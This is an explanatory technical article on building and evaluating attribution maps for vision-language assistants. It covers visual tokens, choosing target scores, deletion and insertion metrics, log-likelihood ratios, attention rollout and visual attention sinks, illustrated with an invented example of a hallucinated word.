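# Tracing the answers of vision-language assistants to regions of the image

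## How an image enters an answer, and what an attribution map claims

A vision-language assistant takes an image and text, such as a question, and writes text in reply. LLaVA and Qwen-VL are two much-studied families. Research papers call such systems large vision-language models (LVLMs), multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or VLMs. The assistant converts the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model then produces the reply one word or word piece at a time, conditioned on those vectors and the input text. An attribution map gives each region of the image a score for how much it contributed to a chosen word in the reply.

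People make these maps to debug wrong answers, especially to find out why an assistant names things that are not in the picture. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), who introduced the widely used assistant LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, warn that it still hallucinates and should be used with caution in critical applications such as medicine.

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to describe a photograph of a slice of cake on a white plate, with no fork in the picture. The assistant writes "a slice of cake on a white plate next to a fork". "Fork" is a hallucinated object word, and it has two possible sources. Something in the image, perhaps a bright line along the rim of the plate, may have made the word more likely. Or the image may have had little influence, because cake, plates and forks occur together in so much text that the preceding words alone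 make "fork" a good guess. This second source is called the language prior.

Language can outweigh the image in real assistants too. In *LVLM-Interpret*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B about the door of a garbage truck in a photograph. The model answered that the door was open or closed depending on how they phrased the question, even though the photograph stayed the same.

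### From pixels to visual tokens

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical assistant as a vision encoder followed by a projector and a language model. The projector is one kind of connector, the component that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained to match images with captions. The connector is a small two-layer network, and the language model is Vicuna v1.5. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three-part structure in a newer family of models.

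When LLaVA-1.5 processes the cake photograph, its encoder receives a square of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches 14 pixels on a side. The patches form a 24 by 24 grid (336 / 14 = 24), 576 in all, the count that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports for this model. The encoder passes information among the patches and outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The connector then converts each vector to the length the language model uses for words, which is 5,120 numbers in the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The converted vectors are the visual tokens.

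The original LLaVA did the conversion with a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write it as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v,$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors, $W$ is the learned matrix and $H_v$ holds the visual tokens. Version 1.5 replaced the matrix with the two-layer network but kept one token per patch, so a score for a token is also a score for a known square of the picture. Not every assistant is so convenient. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder features into one visual token, and other designs resample the features into a shorter list or split large images into tiles.

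Even with one token per patch, a visual token matches its patch in position but only partly in content. It already carries information from other patches when it leaves the encoder, and the language model mixes that information further. In *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) cite earlier work in which removing half of the visual tokens did not reduce performance, and they interpret this as a sign that the link between a token and its region is often lost. The result is weak evidence for a lost link, because redundancy among the tokens would also explain it. Still, because of the mixing, a bright square on an attribution map does not prove that the evidence came from exactly those 14 by 14 pixels.

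### From visual tokens to words

The language model receives a single sequence containing the visual tokens, the user's text and the answer so far. It processes the sequence in layers, and each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every position.

Positions exchange information through attention. When a layer updates a position, it forms a weighted average of vectors computed from that position and the earlier ones. An attention weight is one vector's share of that average. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes its own set of weights for the position, which add up to 1. The weights describe how the layer mixed its inputs, which is not quite the same as how the mixing affected the answer. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) points out that attention can shift between tokens without much change in the output.

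To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state of the sequence by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "fork", "spoon" and "napkin", with logits of 4, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

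A gradient measures how fast a number, such as a logit, would change if an earlier quantity, such as one component of a visual token, changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network can compute the gradients for all 576 visual tokens.

Because the answer grows token by token, its probability is a product:

$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}),$$

where $I$ is the image, $q$ the user's text, $y_t$ the answer token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the answer tokens before it. For "fork" the relevant factor depends on the photograph, on the request for a description, and on "a slice of cake on a white plate next to a". The image can thus reach the word "fork" by two routes. Visual tokens can influence the prediction directly, or they can first produce "cake" and "plate", which then make "fork" likely. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) writes both routes into its definition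 of the task, which is to attribute a selected token or span to its supporting input evidence.

### What the map asserts

Methods for explaining image classifiers start from a score that the classifier supplies, such as its probability for "goldfish". Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* that a free-form answer has no such score. Whoever makes the map therefore has to define a target score, which is the number whose dependence on the image the map explains. The simplest choice is the log-probability of one answer token, which for "fork" in the three-word example above is ln 0.67, or about −0.4.

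The attribution map then assigns a share of that target score, or of its sensitivity, to each region. LVLM-Interpret, a tool by Ben Melech Stan and colleagues for inspecting LLaVA and similar assistants, computes a relevance score for each patch, arranges the scores in the layout of the image and enlarges the grid to the image's size by interpolation. It produces a separate map for each generated token, so the maps for "cake" and "fork" attribute different target scores, even though both words are in the same sentence about the same photograph.

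Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision than others. This claim can be tested and can be wrong. Such maps also rely on the assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out but do not endorse. Neural networks may not satisfy this assumption. If the rim of the plate and a shadow beside it suggest a fork only when both are present, there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between them, but a map still assigns a number to each.

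### Faithfulness and plausibility

People praise attribution maps for plausibility and for faithfulness, and researchers have often conflated the two. Plausibility is how convincing a map is to a person, which in practice means how well it matches where a person would look or an outline an annotator drew. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, whether or not a person would expect it.

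Faithfulness and looking correct are separate properties of an attribution map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that labels a photograph "car" because of the road under the car. A map that highlights the road is faithful, but it looks mistaken and would score poorly against a box drawn around the car. If the map for the same classifier highlighted the car instead, most viewers would accept it at a glance, although it would misstate the cause of the prediction.

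Neither a correct answer nor a sensible-looking attribution map is evidence of the other. Xing and colleagues show counting questions on which LLaVA-1.5 gave the wrong number although its map highlighted the right objects, and others on which it gave the right number although the map highlighted other parts of the image.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that nobody should use human judgement or human labels to evaluate faithfulness. They argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. To show how usefulness can mislead, they describe a fictional tool for a text model that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right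 answers, but the highlights would give them no information about how the model reached those answers.

The rule is hard to avoid for "fork", because no annotator can mark where the evidence for a fork ought to lie in a picture without one. It may seem strict for "cake", since most people would expect the cake to play a part.

The remaining tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes that researchers rely on proxies because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. It adds that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

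### Four ways to score a map

The usual proxies for faithfulness are the deletion and insertion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. For the deletion score, one replaces the pixels of each region with a neutral filling, such as a constant colour, one region at a time from the highest ranked on the map to the lowest, and records the target score after each step. If the map ranks the regions that matter highest, the target score drops sharply early on and the area under its curve is small. The numbers below are invented.

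| Share of regions deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score, regions removed in the map's order | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Target score, straight-line fall | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The area of each strip is the average of two neighbouring scores times the step width, 0.25. For the map's order, the areas are 0.175, 0.075, 0.0375 and 0.0125, for a total of 0.30. The straight-line fall gives 0.50. A lower area is better, so this map scores better than the straight line.

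The insertion score instead starts from a baseline image, which is blurred, blank or noisy to stand for "no visual evidence", and restores the regions in the map's order. Scores of 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 would give an area of 0.70, and for this score, a larger area is better.

Both calculations assume a target score that runs from 1 for the original image to 0 for the baseline. Xing and colleagues rescale their scores this way before comparing assistants. Without the rescaling, a word with an initial probability of 0.3 would tend to have a small deletion area even if its map were poor.

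Their results also give an idea of realistic scores. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions from MMVP, a benchmark of images that CLIP fails to tell apart, after removing questions that the assistants could answer largely without the image. Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method, scored 0.679 for deletion and 0.441 for insertion. Their own method scored 0.366 for deletion and 0.811 for insertion, but it had an advantage because it searches for the mask that does best on both. A separate weakness of both scores is that they depend on how the model responds to damaged pictures.

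Overlap and pointing compare the map with an annotated object, so they measure plausibility. To compute overlap, one keeps the regions that score above a threshold and usually divides the area they share with the outlined object by the total area the two cover. If the cake occupies 100 patches and the map keeps 80, of which 60 lie on the cake, the overlap is 60 / 120 = 0.50. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used a version of this ratio on RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with phrases that each pick out one object. Their thresholded maps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 66.2 per cent on the RefCOCO validation set.

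The pointing test checks only whether the map's highest point falls on the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it as the "Pointing Game", with a tolerance of 15 pixels around the object, about one patch's width in LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the total of hits and misses, averaged over object categories. These figures need to be compared with the accuracy of always pointing at the centre of the image, which was 69.5 per cent on the PASCAL VOC07 photographs and 27.7 per cent on the more crowded COCO photographs.

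The same paper lists a typical failure in which the map highlights the faucet when the target object is a sink, because the two so often occur together. This is a miss under the pointing test, but the map was faithful if the network did recognise sinks by their faucets.

One can compute all four scores for "cake" but only deletion and insertion for "fork", because there is no object for the map to overlap with or point at.

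### The order of work

To explain the word "fork", one first chooses a target, here the log-probability of that token given the words before it. One then scores the 576 visual tokens, or regions of the image, by their contribution to the target, using attention, gradients, the hidden states of the visual tokens or removal. The next step is to place the scores back over the pixels and test the resulting map, at least by deletion and insertion. Diagnosis comes last because an untested map cannot show whether "fork" came from something on the plate or from the words "cake" and "plate".

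## Choosing which words to explain and how to score them

A free-form answer has no single class score because the assistant computes new probabilities at every step, and the number of steps varies with the answer. The sentence "a slice of cake on a white plate next to a fork" has at least twelve probabilities, one for each word. Getting a target score requires choosing which of these probabilities to explain and how to combine them.

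### One token, a word or the whole answer

The smallest target to explain is one answer token. That is enough for "fork" if the vocabulary contains the whole word, but many words are split into several tokens. When Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, it answered Leonardo da Vinci, with the name split into "Leon", "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci". Blurring the picture hardly changed the probabilities of the tokens after "Leon". Once an answer about a painting includes "Leon", the text alone makes the rest of the name obvious. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, report the same pattern for a "Nintendo Wii console". The first token, "N", and the word "console" depended on the image, but the tokens between them did not.

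A map for "inci" alone would therefore have almost nothing to explain. It is safer to explain the whole name, whose log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces. A piece whose probability does not depend on the image adds a constant to this sum and does not change the map. Averaging the probabilities instead can make a near-total loss of evidence look moderate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blurring lowers "Leon" from 0.60 to 0.02 and "ardo" from 0.99 to 0.98. The average falls only from 0.80 to 0.50.

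The same addition works for a phrase or a full answer. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities at the content positions of a generated answer and scores each visual token against that sum. One backward pass yields the sum's gradients, however many tokens it contains. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) instead runs one backward pass for each generated token and merges the maps afterwards. A 100-token description therefore needs 100 passes, but the user can inspect the map for any single word.

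### Logits, probabilities and contrasts

Suppose the target is "fork" alone. One still has to choose between its logit, its probability and its log-probability. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses the logit of the predicted next token. The trouble with a logit is that it can rise without making the word any more likely. If a bright region adds 1 to the logits of "fork", "spoon" and "napkin" alike, "fork" keeps the same probability, yet a map of the logit credits the region with a full point. The log-probability removes this shared part:

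$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{fork}}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_{\text{fork}}}{\partial x} - \sum_{w} p_w \frac{\partial z_w}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is one component of a visual token, $z_w$ is the logit of word $w$ and $p_w$ its probability. The formula also exposes a weakness of log-probability in gradient methods. As $p_{\text{fork}}$ approaches 1, the two terms nearly cancel, and the map of a word the assistant is sure of can come out almost blank even if the image supplied the word. A logit does not fade in this way.

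For a single token, probability and log-probability rank regions removed one at a time in the same order, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The choice matters when the scores of several tokens are added together. Halving a token's probability lowers a sum of log-probabilities by 0.69, whether the fall is from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The same two falls lower a sum of probabilities by 0.45 and 0.01. Improbable words can therefore dominate a sum of log-probabilities, while a sum of probabilities mostly reflects the words the assistant was confident about.

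A contrast scores one word against another by taking the difference between their logits. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, since both probabilities have the same denominator. With logits of 4 for "fork" and 3 for "spoon", the difference is 1, which matches ln(0.67/0.24) up to rounding. This score shows what in the picture favoured "fork" over "spoon". It leaves out anything that only suggested cutlery, which may be what an auditor wants to find.

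For yes-or-no questions, the natural contrast is "yes" minus "no". In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a similar contrast to study wrong answers on RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Their method, EAGLE, searches for small sets of regions that support a chosen output. They restrict the first answer token to "Yes" and "No" and explain the correct one, so for a false "Yes" the map shows which regions would have supported "No". One could also ask the assistant whether the cake photograph contains a fork and explain that answer, but the evidence behind a "yes" may differ from the evidence that led the assistant to write "fork" in its description.

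### Holding the answer fixed

Most of these targets require the probability of the original words given a changed image. Fixed-answer scoring obtains it by appending the original answer's tokens to the same question with the changed image and reading off the probability of each token at its position. Because the whole answer is already in the input, the assistant generates nothing new, and one forward pass scores every token.

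If the assistant writes a new answer for the altered image, its words may not correspond to those of the original. In Xing and colleagues' example, LLaVA-1.5 attributed a fully blurred version of the painting to Vincent van Gogh, in a sentence with a different structure. That sentence has no position at which to score "Leon", and comparing the two sentences word by word would be meaningless. Regenerating the answer does show whether the user would have received a different reply. Chen and colleagues switch to it for that purpose, removing regions until the assistant's written answer to a RePOPE question becomes correct.

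If the answer is kept fixed while the photograph is blurred, the words "a slice of cake on a white plate next to a" stay in the input, along with the information they carry from the original photograph. The score for "fork" therefore measures only the photograph's direct influence on that word. Any indirect influence through "cake" and "plate" is counted as coming from the text.

### The log-likelihood ratio

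Xing and colleagues use fixed-answer scoring to find out which words of an answer depend on the image at all. They score the answer twice, with the image $I$ and with a blurred baseline image $\tilde I$. Each answer probability is a product over tokens, so taking logarithms turns both into sums, and the difference between them splits into one term per token:

$$\log P(y \mid I, q) - \log P(y \mid \tilde I, q) = \sum_{t} \underbrace{\left[\log P(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid \tilde I, q, y_{<t})\right]}_{\text{LLR}_t}.$$

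The term $\text{LLR}_t$ is the log-likelihood ratio of token $t$. It is 0 if blurring does not change the token's probability and negative if blurring makes the token more likely. A value of 1 means the token is about 2.7 times as probable with the image as without it. The three object words for the cake photograph have the following scores, calculated from invented probabilities.

| Word | With the image | Blurred | Log-likelihood ratio |
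|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.40 |
| plate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| fork | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The ratio for the complete answer is a useful check before making a map. Xing and colleagues found that blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30 per cent on about a quarter of the MMVP questions. A fall of 30 per cent corresponds to a total ratio of only 0.36. For Cambrian, an assistant with several vision encoders, the same was true of just 3.3 per cent of the MMVP answers.

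To choose tokens, Xing and colleagues keep those whose ratio exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ and always leave out the first token of the answer. The target score is then the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that remain. The ratio itself serves only to select them. (The value $\alpha = 0.2$ in their supplement is a decay rate for the mask optimisation, a separate quantity with the same symbol.)

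They skip the first token because it is often very sensitive to blurring for a reason unrelated to any object. It tends to determine the form of the sentence. For example, the answer about the painting began with "Yes" when the picture was sharp and with "The" when it was blurred. Skipping the first token works for descriptions and full-sentence answers but fails for short ones. If the whole reply is "Yes", no token is left to explain, and if an explanation follows the "Yes", the rule discards the token that Chen and colleagues treat as the decision.

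### What selection gained

Xing and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler targets for LLaVA-1.5-7B: the joint probability of the whole answer, and keywords that an off-the-shelf tool extracted from the text alone. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. MMStar and CV-Bench are further sets of questions about images.

| Questions and score | Tokens selected by ratio | Joint probability | Keywords |
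|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, deletion | 0.366 | 0.403 | 0.367 |
| MMVP, insertion | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.809 |
| MMStar, deletion | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.302 |
| MMStar, insertion | 0.953 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| CV-Bench, deletion | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.402 |
| CV-Bench, insertion | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.899 |

Selection has the best overall record, but often by a small margin. Joint probability did slightly better than selection on MMStar deletion and CV-Bench insertion. Keywords tied with selection on CV-Bench deletion and came within 0.002 of it on both MMVP scores. Selection's clearest gains are in insertion, where it beat joint probability by 0.047 on MMStar and keywords by 0.066 on CV-Bench.

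The table gives no error margins, and the samples are fairly small. Xing and colleagues' filter for image-dependent questions kept only about 105 of MMVP's 300 questions (35 per cent), and a gap of 0.001 on so few means little. The filter also removed the questions whose answers depend most on the language prior, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the three targets behave on words like "fork".

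Joint probability likely does so well because, by the arithmetic above, words that ignore the image add constants that cancel when one compares regions. Selection should matter more for long answers, where hundreds of small fluctuations can add up. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) measured image dependence across 1,050,423 tokens of written reasoning about geometry problems and found that the most dependent 3.2 per cent accounted for 74.1 per cent of the total.

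### The word that selection discards

In the cake example, a threshold of 1 keeps "cake" and drops "plate" and "fork". The resulting map shows where the evidence for the cake is, so even a good map is no use to an auditor who wants to know why the assistant mentioned a fork. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would keep "plate" but still drop "fork".

Real hallucinated words often fall on the wrong side of such a line. Shen, Wu and Rajan had a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and compared each token's probability under the clean image, $p$, with its probability under a very noisy one, $p^*$. Their measure is

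$$d = \frac{p - p^*}{\max(p, p^*)},$$

and they call a token image-invariant if $d$ lies between −0.25 and 0.25. For words that the image makes more likely, $d$ equals $1 - e^{-\text{LLR}}$, with noise taking the place of blur, so their upper limit corresponds to a ratio of only 0.29. Even with a limit this low, the image-invariant group contained most of the object words, both the correct ones and the hallucinated ones. A low ratio therefore cannot by itself separate the two, a problem that belongs to diagnosis.

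In EAGLE's evaluation, Chen and colleagues also use a cut-off, defining "sensitive tokens" as those whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the entire image is masked. They call the score a logit, although their formulas use probabilities. On the probability scale, "cake" changes by 0.87, "plate" by 0.20 and "fork" by 0.07, so again only "cake" passes. An absolute cut-off and a ratio can favour different words. A word that falls from 0.10 to 0.01 has a log ratio of 2.3 but changes by only 0.09, while a word that falls from 0.95 to 0.60 has a log ratio of only 0.46 but changes by 0.35.

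Chen and colleagues use the sensitive tokens to test maps, but claim that EAGLE needs no token selection to make them, because words driven by the language prior don't affect its attribution. This is true of a word whose probability does not change at all, since EAGLE's target is built from a sum of token probabilities under a fixed answer, and a constant term cannot change the ranking of regions. But the sum still gives the most weight to the words whose probabilities change most. In the cake sentence, blurring lowers the three object probabilities by 1.14 in total, and "cake" accounts for 0.87 of that. A map for the full sentence would therefore be mostly a map for "cake", even without a threshold for selecting words.

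The choice of words also affects how good a method looks. When only the sensitive tokens were scored instead of all tokens, EAGLE's deletion score on captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 0.455 to 0.281, and its lead over the best rival on this measure grew from 11.9 to 26.3 per cent. Papers that score different sets of words are therefore hard to compare, even if they report deletion for the same assistant and photographs.

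Chen and colleagues also object to the ratio itself. Restoring an image piece by piece may raise a word's probability and then lower it again, so comparing only the full image with no image can miss a strong effect. For "fork", a glint on the rim might raise the probability and a clear view of the bare table beside the plate might lower it. Blurring removes both, so the low ratio of 0.12 reflects only their net effect and doesn't rule out a large effect from one region.

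### Weights and whole distributions

GLIMPSE favours some words over others with weights rather than a threshold. It weights each token's map by the probability the assistant gave the token, multiplied by the token's relevance to the prompt. Removing the probability factor lowered agreement with human attention maps from 1.014 to 0.798 on a standard measure, and removing both factors lowered it to 0.780. These figures measure plausibility, so they do not show that the weighted map is more faithful.

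The weights have the same effect on hallucinated words as a threshold. In one of Shen's examples, an assistant says that some dishes contain noodles when they don't. The word "noodles" gets a low weight, mainly because the assistant had little confidence in it, and it nearly vanishes from the map of the full answer. The word's separate map still highlights an area with nothing noodle-like in it. A word hallucinated with high confidence would not have its weight reduced in this way. Shen also keeps function words such as "is" and "of" in the combined map because they often produce clean maps, which is a reason to be cautious about filtering by part of speech.

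Other measures look past the chosen word to the whole set of probabilities at its position. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure of how far two distributions differ, between the predictions with and without the image. It then divides each token's value by the total over the answer. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a direct link to the log-likelihood ratio:

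$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{w} P(w \mid I, q, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{P(w \mid I, q, y_{<t})}{P(w \mid \tilde I, q, y_{<t})}.$$

The KL divergence averages the log ratio of a word's probability with the image to its probability without it, over every word the assistant could have written next, weighted by the words' probabilities with the image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) explains why a simpler measure, the change in the assistant's uncertainty, is inadequate. If the text makes the assistant confident of one word and the image makes it equally confident of another, its uncertainty is unchanged even though its prediction changed, but the KL divergence is large.

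Divergence is the better guide to where in a long answer the image mattered, while the log ratio of a single word is the better guide to whether the image supported the word the user read. Suppose the only candidates are "fork", "spoon" and "napkin", with probabilities of 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05 for the sharp photograph and 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 for the blurred one. The KL divergence is about 0.59, mostly because the image shifts probability from "napkin" to "spoon", but the log ratio for "fork" is only 0.12. The image therefore had a large effect on the candidates overall but barely raised the probability of "fork", the word that appeared in the answer.

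### When to select and when to name the word

Automatic selection suits questions about many answers at once, such as whether two assistants rely on different parts of the image across a thousand replies. Picking the words by hand is impractical at that scale, and a rule at least treats every reply the same way. For short answers, the joint log-probability is a reasonable substitute that needs no threshold. Reports of the results should include the selected words and any threshold used, because a different choice may produce a different map.

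When the question concerns a particular word, that word should be selected by hand, whatever its ratio. The target for "fork" is the log-probability of all its pieces with the preceding words held fixed, or the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" if the disputed answer was a yes or a no. The ratio is still worth computing, because Xing and colleagues warn that their mask search may not work when the original and blurred images have close scores, as they do here, and they suggest other methods for such cases. Programs that draw maps often rescale the scores within each picture, as *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* does, so a total effect of 0.12 can look as vivid as one of 3.40. Anyone who shows the map for "fork" should print the 0.12 beside it.

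## Turning attention over visual tokens into a map

The quickest way to score the 576 visual tokens of the cake photograph is to use the attention weights, which the assistant already computes. One forward pass over the photograph, the request and the fixed answer gives the weights for every word of the answer, with no backward pass and no altered images.

An attention map shows where the position that predicts "fork" drew its input from. It cannot show what favoured "fork" over another word, because the attention weights are the same whether one wants to explain the score of "fork", "spoon" or "napkin". Concluding that a bright region also supported "fork" requires an extra assumption, which is more reasonable for some attention heads than for others.

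### Picking the row, the columns and the heads

In layer $\ell$ and head $h$, the attention weights form a table $A^{(\ell,h)}$ with one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position that supplies it.

The map for an answer token uses the attention row of the position that predicts it, one place before the token itself. When the assistant writes "next to a fork", it predicts "fork" at the position where "a" is the input, so the map for "fork" uses the row of "a". If a word is split into several tokens, each has its own row. In "Leonardo", split into "Leon" and "ardo", the map for "ardo" uses the row of "Leon".

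Next, keep only the columns of the visual tokens. In LLaVA the system instructions come before the image, so the visual tokens start at some offset $s$ that one has to look up in the processed input. An offset that is wrong by one shifts the whole map sideways by a patch. Finally, choose a set $S$ of layers and heads and average over it:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(\ell,h) \in S} A^{(\ell,h)}[\,i-1,\; s+j\,], \qquad j = 0, \dots, 575,$$

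where $i$ is the position of the answer token in the sequence. Counting from 0, score $m_j$ goes into row $\lfloor j/24 \rfloor$ and column $j \bmod 24$ of the grid, so $m_{100}$ lands in row 4, column 4.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so $S$ can contain between 1 and 1,024 tables. For a sequence of 700 positions, all the tables together hold about 500 million numbers, or 1 gigabyte at two bytes each. Mapping one word requires only about 590,000 of them, so discarding the rest layer by layer saves memory. Fast implementations of attention never store the tables, so getting them usually requires switching to a slower one.

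The usual off-by-one error is to take the row in which "fork" is already the input. That row helps to predict whatever follows "fork" and cannot have influenced "fork" itself. The mistake is easy to miss because the wrong row often gives a plausible map. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) asked the assistant LLaVA-OneVision-7B to name the fruit in a photograph. Attention to the image was high when the model produced "strawberry" and again at the next step, when "strawberry" was the input. They attribute the second peak to the match between the word and the picture. If "fork" is hallucinated, the wrong row could falsely suggest that the word came from something in the image, because a position whose input is "fork" may attend to whatever most resembles a fork, even if that region had no part in producing the word.

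The assistant reads the words in the user's question rather than predicting them, so a map of one of those words uses that word's own row.

### Attention rollout

A plain average over layers treats column $j$ as patch $j$ throughout, even though each layer mixes the positions further. Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, follows the weights back through the layers to the input. One averages the heads of each layer into a single table $A^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results:

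$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \tilde A^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + A^{(\ell)}\right).$$

The identity stands for the residual connection, through which each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$ that would come from input $j$ if copying and attention were the only operations in the network.

The trouble is that every multiplication takes weighted averages of rows, and repeated averaging makes the rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient,

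$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \left| R_{ij} - R_{kj} \right|,$$

which is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have nothing in common. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. If each of 32 layers had a coefficient of 0.9, the rollout's would be at most $0.9^{32} \approx 0.034$, and any two rows would overlap by at least 96.6 per cent. The map for "fork" would then be almost the same as the map for "cake".

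Biccari and colleagues point out that the rows can all approach a shared row that isn't uniform. A rollout map can therefore have bright patches and still contain almost no information about the chosen word. Their measurements come from small Transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic data, and the rows in those models did grow more alike with depth.

In an assistant, the weight accumulates on the first token of the sequence. That token has nothing before it, so it attends only to itself, and weight that reaches it never leaves. Suppose every later position gives the first token 0.3 of its attention in each layer, about the average that Gupta and colleagues plot for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. After the halving for the residual connection, each layer moves 15 per cent of the remaining weight to the first token. After 32 layers, $0.85^{32}$, or about 0.6 per cent, of the weight is left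 for all the other tokens, including the visual ones.

One can rescale that remainder into a picture, but the picture may depend more on position in the sequence than on the image. *AtMan* (2023), which adapted rollout to a model that generates text, reports large artefacts at the last two image patches and suggests they may come from the causal mask, which prevents attention to later positions. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* also proposes attention flow, an alternative that treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from a word back to each input. Its computation grows with $d^2 n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $d n^2$ for rollout. With 32 layers and 700 tokens, the difference is a factor of about 16 million, so attention flow is not a practical substitute here.

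### LVLM-Interpret

The other approach is to inspect the layers separately. LVLM-Interpret, an early tool by Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, lets a user pick words from the answer and see how strongly they attend to each patch in a given layer and head. The user can also pick patches and see which answer words attend to them.

Users can test an impression from the map by editing the image and asking again. In one case, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues recoloured a man's shirt purple and then green, and LLaVA's answer about its colour changed to match. This change is better evidence that the answer depended on the shirt than any heat map would be.

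The tool can also search for a small set of tokens that explains a word. For "yellow", it starts with the 50 visual tokens that have the highest attention, learns a graph of their dependencies from the last layer's attention weights, and collects tokens at increasing distance from "yellow" in the graph. Masking the collected tokens should change the word. The search depends on its starting list, and high attention is a poor way to choose the tokens on it.

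### Visual attention sinks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, examined attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found a few patches that were bright for every word. The same patches drew high attention for "knife" and for "cup", though they were related to neither. Language models also give large weights to some tokens with little meaning, such as commas or the start-of-sequence token. These tokens are called attention sinks, so Kang and colleagues call the patches visual attention sinks. A common explanation for attention sinks is that each row of attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant.

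Since the patches stayed the same from word to word, they looked for a cause in the visual tokens themselves. The start-of-sequence token has a hidden state in which a few components are enormous. In LLaMA-2, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5-7B descends, these are components 1415 and 2533. The sink patches had spikes in the same two components and other patches did not. Kang and colleagues turned this into a score,

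$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D} \sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}},$$

where $x$ is a token's hidden state, $D$ its length and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of spiking components. They plotted the score against attention for 100 questions from MME, a broad benchmark for assistants. The visual tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups, and a threshold of 20 divided them. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a component at that threshold accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length.

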